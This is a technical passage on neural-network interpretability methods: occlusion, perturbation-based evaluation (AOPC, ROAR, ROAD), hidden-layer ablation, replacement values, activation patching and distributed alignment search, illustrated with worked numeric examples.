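Biases should sometimes be included in the denominator. Consider a single unit, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 5)$, with $x = 0.1$. The score is 5.1, and setting $x$ to zero lowers it by only 0.1. With the bias in the denominator, $x$ receives 0.1, as it should. Without it, $x$ receives the whole 5.1. Bach and colleagues allow either choice, noting that the bias's relevance can be returned to the inputs "if necessary", but conservation doesn't determine when this is necessary.

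### Occlusion in data space

Zeiler and Fergus introduced their sliding grey square to test whether a classifier was locating the object or using the surrounding scene. In one photograph, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the side of a car, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", depended most on the wheel. In another, with several people and an Afghan hound, the most active map responded to faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Here too, a strong activation did not mean the output depended on it.

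Ancona and colleagues use a simple version that sets one input at a time to zero, and they show how it relates to the derivative. The fall in the score equals the input's value times the average derivative as that input goes from zero to its actual value:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i = t x_i]}\big)\,dt$$

In the example network, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 from 0 to 0.5, 2 from 0.5 to 1.25, and 0 from 1.25 to 3. Its average over this range is 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the fall of 2. Derivative times input uses only the derivative at $x_1 = 3$, which is zero.

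A grey square or a zero is an arbitrary replacement. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf and colleagues instead average the prediction over plausible values for the hidden part:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

$c$ is the class and $x_{\setminus i}$ is everything in the image except feature $i$. The feature's score is the difference between the log odds of the class when the feature is known and when it is unknown. An approximation that takes little compute copies the same patch from other images. Their improved method draws the patch from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels, and its maps concentrated more closely on the object. A pixel now scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to guess from its neighbours.

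This changes what the method measures. In the example network, suppose plausible values of $x_1$ lie between 2 and 4. The score is the same for all of them, so averaging over plausible replacements gives $x_1$ an importance of zero, although setting it to zero lowers the score by 2. Realistic replacements test whether the score depends on the exact value of $x_1$, but not whether it depends on $x_1$ being large, so they can miss a saturated feature much as the derivative does.

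Patch size also affects the map. Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the network can do without any one of them. For this reason, Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing a single pixel to have no effect, and were surprised to measure one. They still preferred patches of 10 by 10 pixels because single-pixel maps were hard to interpret and very large patches produced blurry maps.

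Occlusion is slow. With 10 sampled replacements per patch, one occlusion method took an average of 20 minutes per image on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 70 minutes on VGG.

### The region-perturbation test

Occlusion can also be used to test other methods. If a heatmap correctly ranks the parts of an image by importance, destroying them one by one, starting with the most important, should make the score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tested heatmaps this way by flipping the pixels of binary images, and Samek and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs.

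The heatmap supplies an ordering of regions $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ with the most relevant first. A function $g$ destroys one region at each step, and the damage accumulates:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right\rangle$$

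The angle brackets mean an average over images. A larger AOPC means that the score fell sooner.

In the example network, with zero as the replacement value, an ordering that puts $x_1$ first gives falls of 0, 2 and 3, and an AOPC of about 1.67. Putting $x_2$ first gives falls of 0, 1 and 3, and an AOPC of about 1.33. The epsilon rule without biases therefore scores higher than both the epsilon rule with biases and the plain derivative. The score depends only on the order of the features, so the alpha-beta rule's values of 2.54 and 0.46 get the same score as 2 and 1.

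### What Samek and colleagues found

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity maps, LRP and deconvolution, with a random ordering as a baseline. Deconvolution is an earlier method from Zeiler and Fergus that runs a network's layers in reverse to project activations back to the pixels. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. They used one classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both scene collections.

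Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced selected regions with uniform random noise. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. They used noise because they counted a region as relevant if arbitrary replacements, not just carefully designed ones, lower the score.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. The sensitivity maps did worst, and on SUN397 they fell below the random ordering, so destroying the regions with the largest derivatives did less damage than destroying regions picked at random. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, the sensitivity maps did clearly better than random, at least at first.

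Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 images lie outside its training distribution. The derivative at such an image describes small variations of the function in a region that training didn't constrain. They argue that LRP and deconvolution are less affected because they reflect more of the function than its local slope. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the two datasets may differ in other relevant ways.

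They also give a more general reason why sensitivity maps did poorly. Adversarial examples show that moving all the pixels a little in exactly the direction of the gradient can change a classifier's decision. Random noise in a few regions is a different kind of change, and the regions with the steepest slopes are not necessarily the ones whose destruction harms the classification most.

The result is good evidence that LRP is better than a sensitivity map at finding regions whose destruction lowers the score, but weaker evidence about derivative-based measures in general. The sensitivity maps used the size of the derivative and discarded its sign, so they could rank a region highly for being evidence against the class, and destroying such a region may raise the score. The comparison also left out derivative times input, the method most similar to the epsilon rule, so it doesn't show how much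 of LRP's advantage came from the propagation and how much from keeping the sign and multiplying by the input.

Samek and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, pointed out that the test doesn't use conservation and so doesn't favour LRP by design. That seems right. But the AOPC depends on the network as well as the heatmap. As they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the AOPC rose along with the network's accuracy. A larger AOPC is therefore a sign of a better heatmap only when comparing heatmaps for the same network.

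### Masked images and retraining

A photograph with patches of noise is off-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. The score might fall because the noise removes information the network needs, or because the network handles unfamiliar input badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on the masked photographs, reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

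The 90% figure is an extreme case. Samek and colleagues destroyed at most 15.7% of an image, and compared each heatmap with a random ordering that added the same amount of noise. This controls for the confusion that noise causes wherever it is added, but not for any extra harm it does in particular places.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
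2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure how far their accuracy has fallen. A better method causes a larger fall.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three large image collections. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, made the rankings worse. Two other variants, one that averages the squared noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than chance. The study didn't test LRP, so its results neither confirm nor overturn LRP's lead over sensitivity maps.

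A drawback of retraining is that the network under test is no longer the one that produced the heatmap. Hooker and colleagues respond that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. They acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the effect of retraining on generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They take this as a success for ROAR.

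But all 16 features also share a noise term ten times the size of the signal. A linear model fitted by least squares uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model therefore relies on the 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly detects this. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using the 4 informative features alone. ROAR measures whether features carry information that some network could learn to use and could not get from the other features. This is worth knowing, but it differs from what a given network relies on.

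### Masks that carry information

The shape of a mask can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and a retrained network can learn to classify the image from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, and a good heatmap looks bad. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that class information can leak through the mask's shape alone, and that the leak is significant for popular methods on real data. It proposed ROAD, which changes how the test removes pixels. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) raises the same problem, but instead of removing pixels it uses networks with a planted trigger, so that the right answer is known.

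Smoothness itself gives a map an advantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the method under study performed slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but matched them once its maps were blurred.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied this effect by blurring maps from a range of methods and baselines on three image collections. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about the network. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

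The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid blocks instead of scattered pixels, and missing blocks are harder to fill in from their surroundings. A test on bird photographs used random masks that did not depend on the network. Removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a map that carries no information about the model gets a better ROAR score than an accurate one. Each image has two pixels, set at random, and the label is the value of the first. The accurate map points to whichever pixel the model uses, which is sometimes the second. The other map always points to the first pixel, and it scores better because removing that pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

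Samek and colleagues didn't retrain their networks, so the networks couldn't learn the shapes of the masks. A preference for blocks could still have affected the results. All the methods used the same grid of regions, but perturbing a heatmap's top regions destroys a larger continuous area when they are side by side than when they are scattered, and Samek and colleagues describe the LRP maps as less noisy than the others.

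### Current practice

Researchers still use Samek and colleagues' test, usually under the name "pixel flipping". *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes it almost unchanged, except that the score is the area under the curve, so smaller is better. Retraining hasn't replaced this test. ROAR requires new networks for every method and every level of removal, and the original study needed 540 altered data sets. ROAR's results also have the problems with masks described above.

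Criticism of masked inputs has continued. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that the common perturbation tests never check whether the altered images are off-distribution, and that there is no known ground truth for checking the tests themselves. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that deleting pixels, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour can all lead a classifier to predict unrelated classes. It also finds that existing tests often do poorly at distinguishing valid heatmaps from randomly generated ones, which is a more serious problem because such a test should at least be able to make that distinction.

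Some recent papers report their results as dependent on the replacement used. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) states that any choice of perturbation introduces its own bias, and presents its scores as valid only for the procedure it used. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fixes the average colour as its main replacement before testing on 1,000 images, then repeats the test with blurred pixels. It also removes pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and scores a heatmap by the gap between the two curves. The second order is a useful control because a network that fails whichever pixels are removed would produce two similar curves and a small gap.

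## Occlusion in hidden layers

In hidden-layer occlusion, the researcher runs the network on the original input and overwrites one feature in one hidden layer. Occluding the input itself, for example by placing a grey square on a photograph, changes the activations of every layer, and the score may fall partly because the altered picture is unusual.

### The procedure

As with the internal derivatives of Leino and colleagues, we start by cutting the network at the chosen layer into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$. The procedure is then:

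1. Run the network on an input $x$, and store the activations $a = h(x)$ and the score $g(a)$.
2. Choose a feature of the layer and a replacement value for it.
3. Copy the stored activations and overwrite the feature in the copy, which gives $a'$.
4. Run only the upper part on $a'$.
5. Record the fall in the score, $g(a) - g(a')$, and go back to step 2 for the next feature.

Researchers score a feature for the whole model by averaging the fall in output over many inputs, or by measuring how far accuracy falls on a data set. Occlusion takes less computation in late layers than in early ones, because the layers below the occluded one run once per input. The layers above it must still run once per feature, which means 4,096 runs per image for the first fully connected layer of VGG16.

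In the example network, setting the saturated feature $u$ to zero lowers the score from 3 to 1, the same drop as setting $x_1$ to zero.

Step 4 can look unnecessary in a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each word or word fragment of the text. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions to these vectors, and a block called an MLP processes each position separately and adds the result. The running total is called the residual stream. If the output score is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, each component's addition makes a direct contribution to the score, which one can calculate without altering anything.

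*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these direct contributions with the effects of replacing components in two reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. A direct contribution leaves out how later layers use a component's output, so it can't replace a measurement that runs those layers.

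### Erasure and averaging

Li and colleagues used the simplest replacement value, zero. Let $S(e)$ be minus the log probability of the correct label on example $e$, and let $S(e, \neg d)$ be the same quantity after setting feature $d$ to zero. The importance of $d$ is the average relative change over the set of examples $E$:

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e, \neg d) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

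(Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the scores they report have the sign given here.) A positive score means the network does worse without the feature, and a negative score means it does better. Li and colleagues used negative scores to find the causes of errors.

Dividing by $S(e)$ gives a lot of weight to inputs on which the network was already confident, so those inputs mostly determine the average. For example, if erasing a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the relative change is about 9.5. An equal drop from 0.50 to 0.41 gives a relative change of only about 0.29.

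The meaning of zero also depends on the activation function. The hidden units in their tagging networks used the hyperbolic tangent, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, so zero is the middle of the range. For a ReLU unit, zero is the bottom of the range and means the unit is off.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* extends its averaging over plausible pixel values to hidden units. Let $z$ be the value of any later unit, or of the output, and let $a_{\setminus i}$ be all the activations in the layer except $a_i$. The expected value of $z$ when unit $i$ is unobserved is

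$$g(z \mid a_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{a_i} p(a_i \mid a_{\setminus i})\; z(a_{\setminus i}, a_i)$$

and the unit's score is the actual value of $z$ minus this expectation.

Averaging the outputs isn't the same as running the network on the average activation. Suppose $u$ in the example network is 0 on half the inputs and 8 on the other half. Its average is 4, which is above the cap, so replacing 5.5 with 4 leaves the score at 3 and gives $u$ an importance of 0. Replacing 5.5 with 0 gives a score of 1, and replacing it with 8 gives a score of 3. The average of these scores is 2, which gives $u$ an importance of 1.

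In their hidden-layer experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues instead removed patches of the image and measured the effect on the hidden units. This shows what activates a unit, but not whether the output depends on it.

### Why remove a feature inside the network

Suppose a photograph contains the same pattern in two patches, and the network has a detector that takes the maximum over all patches. Let the pattern give a response of 1 in each of the two patches and 0 elsewhere, and let the detector contribute three times its activation to the score:

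$$d = \max(p_1, p_2, \dots) = 1, \qquad \text{contribution} = 3d = 3$$

Hiding either patch leaves the other, so the maximum is still 1 and the score does not change. A map made by occluding one patch at a time would therefore assign zero importance to both patches. Setting the detector itself to zero lowers the score by 3, which is the detector's whole contribution.

Hiding both patches together would also work, but we would need to know which patches contain the same pattern. A grid of 100 regions has 4,950 pairs, and testing pairs is not enough if the pattern appears three or more times. The network already groups the patches when it computes the maximum, so occluding the detector takes only one run.

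A drawback is that occluding a detector measures only how much the network relies on that detector. To conclude that the network relies on a pattern such as stripes, one also has to show that the detector responds to stripes and to little else. One way to do this is with image-patch experiments like those of Zintgraf and colleagues, who found one feature map in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to the background.

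Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a set of word embeddings. Dimension 31 dominated almost every task, but they could not tell from the occlusion scores what it encoded. Its magnitude correlated clearly with word frequency ($R^2 = 0.55$), so it probably encodes frequency, at least in part.

One unit may also respond to several features. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) traces this observation to work on neural networks in 1986. If a unit responds to both stripes and text, setting it to zero removes part of the network's evidence for each, so the fall in the score can't be attributed to either one.

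### Channels, directions and latents

For these reasons the feature in step 2 is often a group of units. In a convolutional layer it may be a channel, which is the set of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. In a transformer it may be the whole output of an attention head or an MLP block. To occlude such a group, the researcher overwrites all its numbers at once.

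A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across several units, written as a vector $v$ of length 1. The amount of the pattern present in the activations $a$ is the projection $v^\top a$. To change this amount to $r$ and leave everything at right angles to $v$ alone, we compute

$$a' = a + (r - v^\top a)\,v$$

Setting $r = 0$ removes the direction. Setting $r = v^\top \mu$, where $\mu$ is the vector of average activations, replaces the amount of the direction with its average. When $v$ has a 1 for one unit and zeros elsewhere, the formula reduces to occluding that unit.

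In the example network, the pair $(h_A, h_B)$ is $(3, 2.5)$. Setting either unit to zero leaves $u$ above its cap, so the score stays at 3. The direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ captures what the two have in common. Removing it gives

$$a' = (3, 2.5) - (2.75, 2.75) = (0.25, -0.25)$$

so $u$ becomes 0 and the score falls to 1. Occluding this one direction has the same effect as removing both units. (It also gives $h_B$ a negative value, which a ReLU can never produce.)

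Researchers can't list the meaningful directions in a layer as they can list its units. One way to find candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them on any one input. Nadaf writes the reconstruction as

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

where the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and the numbers $f_i$ are the latents, most of which are zero on a given input. To occlude latent $i$ while keeping whatever the reconstruction missed, we subtract its term from the real activations, $a' = a - f_i d_i$. Running the upper part on the reconstruction instead would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the reconstruction error.

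Occluding a latent is different from removing its direction, because dictionary directions may overlap. Take $d_1 = (1, 0)$ with $f_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $f_2 = 5$, and let $b$ be zero. The activations are then $(5, 4)$. Occluding the first latent gives $(3, 4)$. Removing everything along $d_1$ gives $(0, 4)$, and this also removes part of the second latent's contribution.

### Choosing the replacement value

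As in the earlier linear model, the replacement value can even change the sign of the result. Setting $h_C$ to zero lowers the example's score from 3 to 2, but if $h_C$ averages 0.3 over some data set, setting it to that average raises the score to 5.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model does worse after occlusion, deletion and spoofing, and only deletion reflects how much the model needed the feature. Deletion means the model loses information it needed. In spoofing, a poor replacement inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

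Their remedy is to replace the feature with whichever constant does the least damage. Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output and $M(x, r)$ its output with the feature set to $r$. The fitted constant is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, r),\, M(x)\big)$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the altered output is from the original one. The same constant serves for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one.

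To see how the choices differ, suppose $h_C$ is 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.5 on the other half, and keep the assumption that $u$ is 0 on half and 8 on half. Let the loss be the squared change in $y$. The average losses are:

| Replacement value | Loss for $h_C$ | Loss for $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |
| Value from a random other input | 8 | 2 |
| Fitted constant | 4 | 1 |

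The score depends linearly on $h_C$, so the fitted constant for $h_C$ is its average, 0.3. Deletion causes the loss of 4, and spoofing causes the extra 9 under zero replacement and the extra 4 under random replacement. For $u$, the average is 4, which is above the cap, so replacing $u$ with it makes every input look like one with a high $u$. The fitted constant for $u$ is 1, which puts the contribution to the score halfway between its two possible values.

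A replacement chosen independently of the input can't have a lower expected loss than the fitted constant. Li and Janson prove this by treating a random replacement as a mixture of constants. Its loss is then the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

They tested the difference on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with a task called indirect object identification. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appears only once. They occluded each attention head and MLP block in turn. For the median component, the loss with the fitted constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the average, and 17.7% of the loss with a value from another input. They argue that most of what the usual methods measured was spoofing.

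Activation patching, another way to reduce spoofing, takes the replacement from a carefully matched input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps to recall the location. Because the two sentences are nearly the same, most of the information in the replacement fits the rest of the network's activations.

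But matched inputs take work to construct, and many tasks have no natural pairs. Li and Janson also note that a matched replacement still depends on the input, so it may leak information that occlusion was supposed to remove. They ranked the components of GPT-2-small using each method and compared the results with the ranking from matched inputs. The rank correlation was 0.590 for replacement with zero, 0.825 for the average, 0.828 for another input chosen at random, and 0.907 for the fitted constant. If matched inputs are a good standard, the fitted constant is the best of these four alternatives, none of which needs pairs.

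Replacement values also affect the search for circuits, small subsets of a network's connections that suffice for a task. Researchers had worked out a circuit for indirect object identification by hand. When the replacement was the average, a random value or a matched input, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had 84–85% lower loss than the hand-made circuit, which suggests that it was poor. With the fitted constant, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson think the second result is more believable, since people selected the hand-made circuit after studying the mechanism closely.

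They also applied the idea to factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL. An earlier method adds random noise to the words that name a subject, then restores one group of hidden activations at a time to find which ones bring back the correct answer. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With a fitted constant in place of the noise, the best five recovered 42.6%, while the average for the middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant gives a more sharply localized result, but not necessarily a more accurate one, since nobody knows which activations actually matter most for recall in this model.

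The fitted constant takes more computation than the other replacements because it has no formula and has to be found by search. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the average and runs gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, separately for each component. *MIB* minimises the task loss, whereas Li and Janson compare the altered model with the original one. The two methods could therefore give different constants for a component that causes errors.

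Both the average and the fitted constant depend on the data set. If every input in the set is in French, a component that detects French barely varies, and replacing it with either value does no harm even if the model would fail without it. Setting it to zero might reveal that the model relies on it. A researcher studying how the model tells one name from another should probably use a fitted constant or a matched input, while one testing whether the model needs a component at all should include inputs on which the component takes other values.

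### Activations that no input produces

Overwriting a feature can produce a combination of activations that never occurs on a real input, even when each value is ordinary by itself. In the example network, setting $h_A$ to zero gives the pair $(0, 2.5)$. No input produces this pair, because $h_A$ is 0 only when $x_1$ is at most 0, and then $h_B$ is also 0.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$ around some centre. Take one activation at the far right of the disc, with coordinates $(r, 0)$ relative to the centre, and one at the top, $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of the one into the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

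$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

The result lies outside the disc. Enough replacements will also produce a point outside any other shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes, because only in such a box can each unit vary independently of the others.

They also measured the effect in real models by shifting activations along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from one another. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

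Whether this matters depends on the later layers. In the example network, they use only the sum of $h_A$ and $h_B$, so raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output. In general, adding a change $v$ to the activations $a$ has no effect on the next step if the weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, because then $W(a + v) = Wa$. Grant and colleagues call such divergences harmless for claims about the output. The pair $(0, 2.5)$ is also harmless, because it gives $u = 2.5$, a value that real inputs also produce.

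But adding the term $-\mathrm{ReLU}(h_B - h_A)$ to the score makes the same occlusion badly misleading. On real inputs $h_B$ never exceeds $h_A$, so the term is always zero and the network computes the same function as before. Setting $h_A$ to zero, however, activates the term and lowers the score from 3 to 0.5. The resulting occlusion score of 2.5 comes entirely from a pathway that no input can activate, even though it suggests strong reliance on $h_A$.

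Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence pernicious. It can also mislead by confirming a hypothesis, if the unused pathway produces the output that the researcher predicted. They stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. The score of 2.5 accurately describes what happens when someone sets $h_A$ to zero, but it is a poor measure of how the network normally uses $h_A$.

One precaution is to measure how unusual the altered activations are. Nadaf's software fits an average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to natural activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the altered vector,

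$$\sqrt{(a' - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a' - \mu)}$$

which counts a deviation as large if it goes in a direction where activations rarely vary. The software labels a distant replacement harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. These labels are best treated as warnings. A feature that the network really does rely on will also have a large effect, and removing it may also take the activations a long way from normal.

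Another option is to prevent the divergence. When searching for a subspace, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the altered activations towards natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. They call it an initial step rather than a full solution. The penalty applies only where a training procedure chooses the subspace, so it doesn't help someone who sets a given unit to zero.

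### Directions chosen for their effect

The danger is greater when researchers search for a direction with a strong effect. They usually use distributed alignment search, which adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. The replacement value is the component of a second input's activation along $v$, $r = v^\top a_{\text{source}}$. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along the resulting direction can produce the desired output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

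Their small network copies its input to its output through three hidden units:

$$a = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot a_1 + 2 a_2 + 1 \cdot a_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $a_3$. The unit $a_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $a_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one and ignores $a_3$. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives

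$$a' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is 5, the same as if $v$ had carried the input. The disconnected unit's activity differed between the inputs, and the direction turned that difference into activity in the dormant unit.

They found a similar case in GPT-2-small, on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that the MLP block of one middle layer contributed little to the task. They searched for a direction in that block that encodes which name comes first. They then measured how far patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning the preference disappeared. Patching the whole block gave −8%, a slight strengthening of the preference, while patching only the learned direction gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the effect dropped to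 13.5%.

One learned direction that they found in the residual stream behaved differently. It gave 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it. They therefore consider the residual stream a safer place to search than the inside of an MLP block.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the small network's $a_3$, which both sides agree carries the signal. The vector for $a_3$ also has a part that the output weights map to zero. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. Since $a_3$ also fails the test, failing it isn't enough to show that a direction is illusory.

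They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2-small. Patching the learned direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. The percentage measure can be high even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three components with effects of around 50% would together reverse the answer.

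The reply shows that the removal test is unreliable, but it doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP block had a large effect when the whole block, which contains that direction, had almost none.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and let $w$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the activations. For small changes, patching everything changes the output by $w^\top \Delta$, while patching along a direction $v$ changes it by

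$$(w^\top v)(v^\top \Delta)$$

If we divide the layer into orthogonal directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole layer. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, the difference between the inputs does not affect the output, so patching everything has an effect of 0, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This halfway direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part, as Makelov and colleagues described.

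A search that rewards larger effects tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole vector at 18,221 locations in six small language models, and the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one case, a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching the learned direction produced 86%.

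The training objective accounts for most of the excess. At the last vector before the output, patching the whole vector has the same effect as replacing the input, so the correct effect size is known. With the usual objective, which rewards a higher probability for the new answer, the learned directions had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times the correct size across fourteen models. When only the objective was changed, to one that aimed for the correct size, the median error was 3.0%.

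This is good evidence that a larger effect does not by itself show that the right feature has been found. Reporting the effect of the whole vector alongside that of a learned direction would expose many of these cases with little extra work, but not all of them. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, patching all three units from input 5 into input 1 also gives an output of 5, so the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole layer and the comparison does not reveal the problem.

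## What occlusion has found about single units and redundancy

A unit can respond reliably to a feature without the output depending on that unit. In the example network, $h_A$ equals $x_1$ whenever $x_1$ is positive, so its activations justify calling it a detector of $x_1$. But setting $h_A$ to zero leaves the score at 3.

### Class selectivity and damage

Some units in image classifiers are much more active for one class than for any other, and it is natural to assume that the network depends on them most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

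$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for a single class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all of them.

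They used three networks: a small fully connected one for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero in turn (a whole channel in the convolutional networks) and compared the damage with the unit's selectivity. They used zero throughout because, in these networks, it did less damage than replacing a unit's activation with its average.

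On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from occluding it was 0.095, and occluding many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were also no more important than the others.

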